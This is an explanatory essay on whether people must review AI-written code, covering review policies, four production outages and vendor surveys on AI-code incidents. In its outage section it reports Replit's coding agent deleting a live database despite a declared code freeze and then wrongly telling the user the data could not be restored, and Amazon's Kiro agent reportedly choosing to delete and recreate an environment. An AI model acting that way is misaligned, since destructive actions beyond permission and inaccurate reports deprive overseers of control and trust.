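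### Must anyone read the code?

Some teams have stopped reading agents' code. In November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released AWS Emulator, a program that imitates AWS services on a developer's computer. Goldberg (2026) says in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that his team neither wrote nor reviewed any of the code.

His argument depends on having an independent source of correct answers. AWS publishes formal descriptions of its services, and the real services are available for comparison. In his first experiment, an agent wrote tests, corrected them until they passed against the real AWS, and then built an imitation that passed the same tests. A first version of one service took 15 minutes. Turning it into a product took far longer because the team had to build guardrails reliable enough to replace review.

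OpenAI described a similar arrangement in February 2026 for an internal product that its Codex agent had written. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and agents did almost all of the reviewing. The team argued that when agents produce changes much faster than people can read them, correcting mistakes later is less of a burden than waiting for review. It acknowledged that this arrangement would be irresponsible for a team that produces few changes.

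The Linux kernel project lets contributors use AI tools, but only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line that every patch needs. By adding it, the signer certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The signer is also responsible for reviewing any AI-generated code, and the project asks for a separate line that names the tool.

The legal argument for requiring a person to sign a patch is that software can't certify anything on its own behalf. Maintainers also need someone who can explain the patch, since they may have to maintain it for decades. But the rule depends on honesty, because a contributor can sign a patch without reading it.

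The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Goldberg's agents had a working original to copy and much of the kernel has none. The harm from a fault also differs. A fault in the emulator mostly affects a developer who is testing something, while a kernel fault can bring down a hospital's servers. The emulator approach suits work such as rewriting an old program in a new language, where the new program can be checked against the old one. It poorly suits the shop's shipping charges, because somebody has to decide what the right charge is.

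A company can keep human review even at high volume. Jarmak cites a report from March 2026 that the payments company Stripe was merging more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week and still had people review them. The report doesn't describe how carefully they read the code. According to *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), Amazon's top security engineer argues that human approval breaks down under repetition.

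### Four outages and their gates

Whether a gate was missing, bypassed or satisfied matters more for prevention than whether an AI was involved.

| Failure | State of the gate | Who answered publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Absent: the freeze was only an instruction | Replit's chief executive |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Access controls misconfigured; peer review apparently not mandatory | Amazon, which blamed user error |
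| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Reportedly bypassed for one change | Amazon, which disputed the role of AI |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Apparently satisfied | Microsoft, in an initial report |

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, an online development platform. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. By his public account, the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

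Lemkin had ordered the freeze in a conversation with the agent, but nothing in the platform enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and called the deletion unacceptable. The company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, a much stronger control than another warning to the agent. Lemkin had given the right order but couldn't make it binding, so blaming him would have made him a moral crumple zone, a person held responsible for a failure he had little power to prevent.

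In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows AWS customers their spending, failed in one region. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells such tools, which makes a story about outages caused by AI particularly unwelcome.

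Both explanations can be true. The permissions allowed an action they should have prevented, and the agent chose a drastic course that a person might have avoided. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that no such review was required before, at least for this kind of access. In its statement, Amazon doesn't name the "user" or say who had configured the role.

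The March 2026 outages at Amazon's online store were much larger. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, and about 120,000 orders were lost. On 5 March, another outage reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders. Kotak Neo, which relays these figures from internal records, adds that one incident was partly linked to Amazon's AI assistant Q. It says that in another case someone deployed a change without the full documentation and approval process, but doesn't specify which outage that was.

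*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a new rule at Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies that the rule exists. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the newspaper also saw two versions of an internal document. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but someone removed the reference before staff met to discuss the outages.

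Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines, because "AI-assisted" covers advice as well as code. The removed reference could have been true but embarrassing, or a mistake that somebody corrected, and it is unclear from the reports which it was.

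The wiki incident exposes a weakness in any gate that singles out AI-written code. A person took the action, so no marker on a commit would have shown that an AI tool was involved. A sign-off rule like the reported one would have worked only if the engineer had chosen to disclose that the advice came from an AI tool.

Amazon reportedly tightened its gates for everyone. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deployment. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, which concerned special rules for people who use AI. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of the same reporting, lists bypassed authorization requirements among the causes. If engineers could bypass the old requirement, adding a second reviewer won't help unless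 Amazon also prevents the bypass.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, told staff that availability had not been good. Amazon accepted in a public statement that its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. Amazon was probably right to admit an organizational failure, since a single engineer with bad advice shouldn't be able to stop millions of orders.

**Microsoft 365.** On 13 November 2026, Outlook was down for most of the day and Teams failed for businesses worldwide. According to Microsoft's initial report, as summarized in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), the company had released a fix in July for the gateway servers in front of Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before that load occurred.

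Microsoft says that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Woodruff concludes that people wrote, reviewed and tested the software in the traditional way. This is plausible but goes further than the statement he reports. There is no sign that anyone bypassed a gate.

Most features of a good decision record would not have helped. The approval may well have named the right commit and owner. An expiry date would not have affected software that was already running. The fix might also have passed a gradual release to a few customers at a time, since it caused no trouble for months. A test that reproduced the load would have caught the problem, if someone had thought of that load in July.

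Woodruff concludes that companies shouldn't weaken review when even their best process fails. The same facts also show that careful review can miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, discusses the AWS disruption of October 2025, in which two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the address of a major database service. He argues that people who blame AI for every outage miss the mechanism that made the outage possible.

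### The October 2026 outage survey

In a survey by Undo, a debugging software company, 81% of engineering leaders said their organization had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. LeadDev covered the survey in October 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the respondents were 300 senior leaders at large US and UK companies, surveyed in July and August. Their companies all develop critical software on complex codebases, so they are more exposed to serious incidents than most companies and more similar to Undo's likely customers.

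The 81% counts organizations with at least one incident, and a large organization makes many changes. If it makes *n* AI-assisted changes in six months and each has a chance *q* of causing an incident, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 1,000 changes, a result of 81% implies a *q* of about 0.17%, or one incident in every 600 changes. With 100 changes, it implies one in every 60. The survey's headline figure is consistent with either rate, and the survey gives no comparable figure for code that people wrote. Whether an incident is "linked to" a change is also a matter of opinion, as Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times shows.

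Two of Undo's other findings are more relevant to gates. The leaders said that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, and 79% said their release cycles are no faster than before AI. Few leaders can have measured how well their teams understand code, so the 35% is best read as an impression.

Other vendors report similar results. Qodo, which sells code-review tools, based *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) on responses from 500 US engineers and engineering leaders. A quarter of their organizations had suffered a complete outage that respondents blamed directly on AI-generated code. According to IT Brief UK, a survey by Lightrun, a reliability-engineering company, found that 43% of AI-generated code needed manual debugging in production even after passing tests.

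In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 62% of technology leaders said their teams ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line. Most rated it better than human code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents once it shipped. AI-written faults may be harder to see, or companies may be releasing more code. New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems, and 96% of its respondents thought such monitoring was important.

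Each sponsor sells the kind of product its survey found a need for, though the answers may still be true. Incidents linked to AI code are evidently common in large companies. To find out whether a gate reduces these incidents, a company would have to count incidents per change separately for AI-written and human-written code, and record which gate each faulty change had passed.
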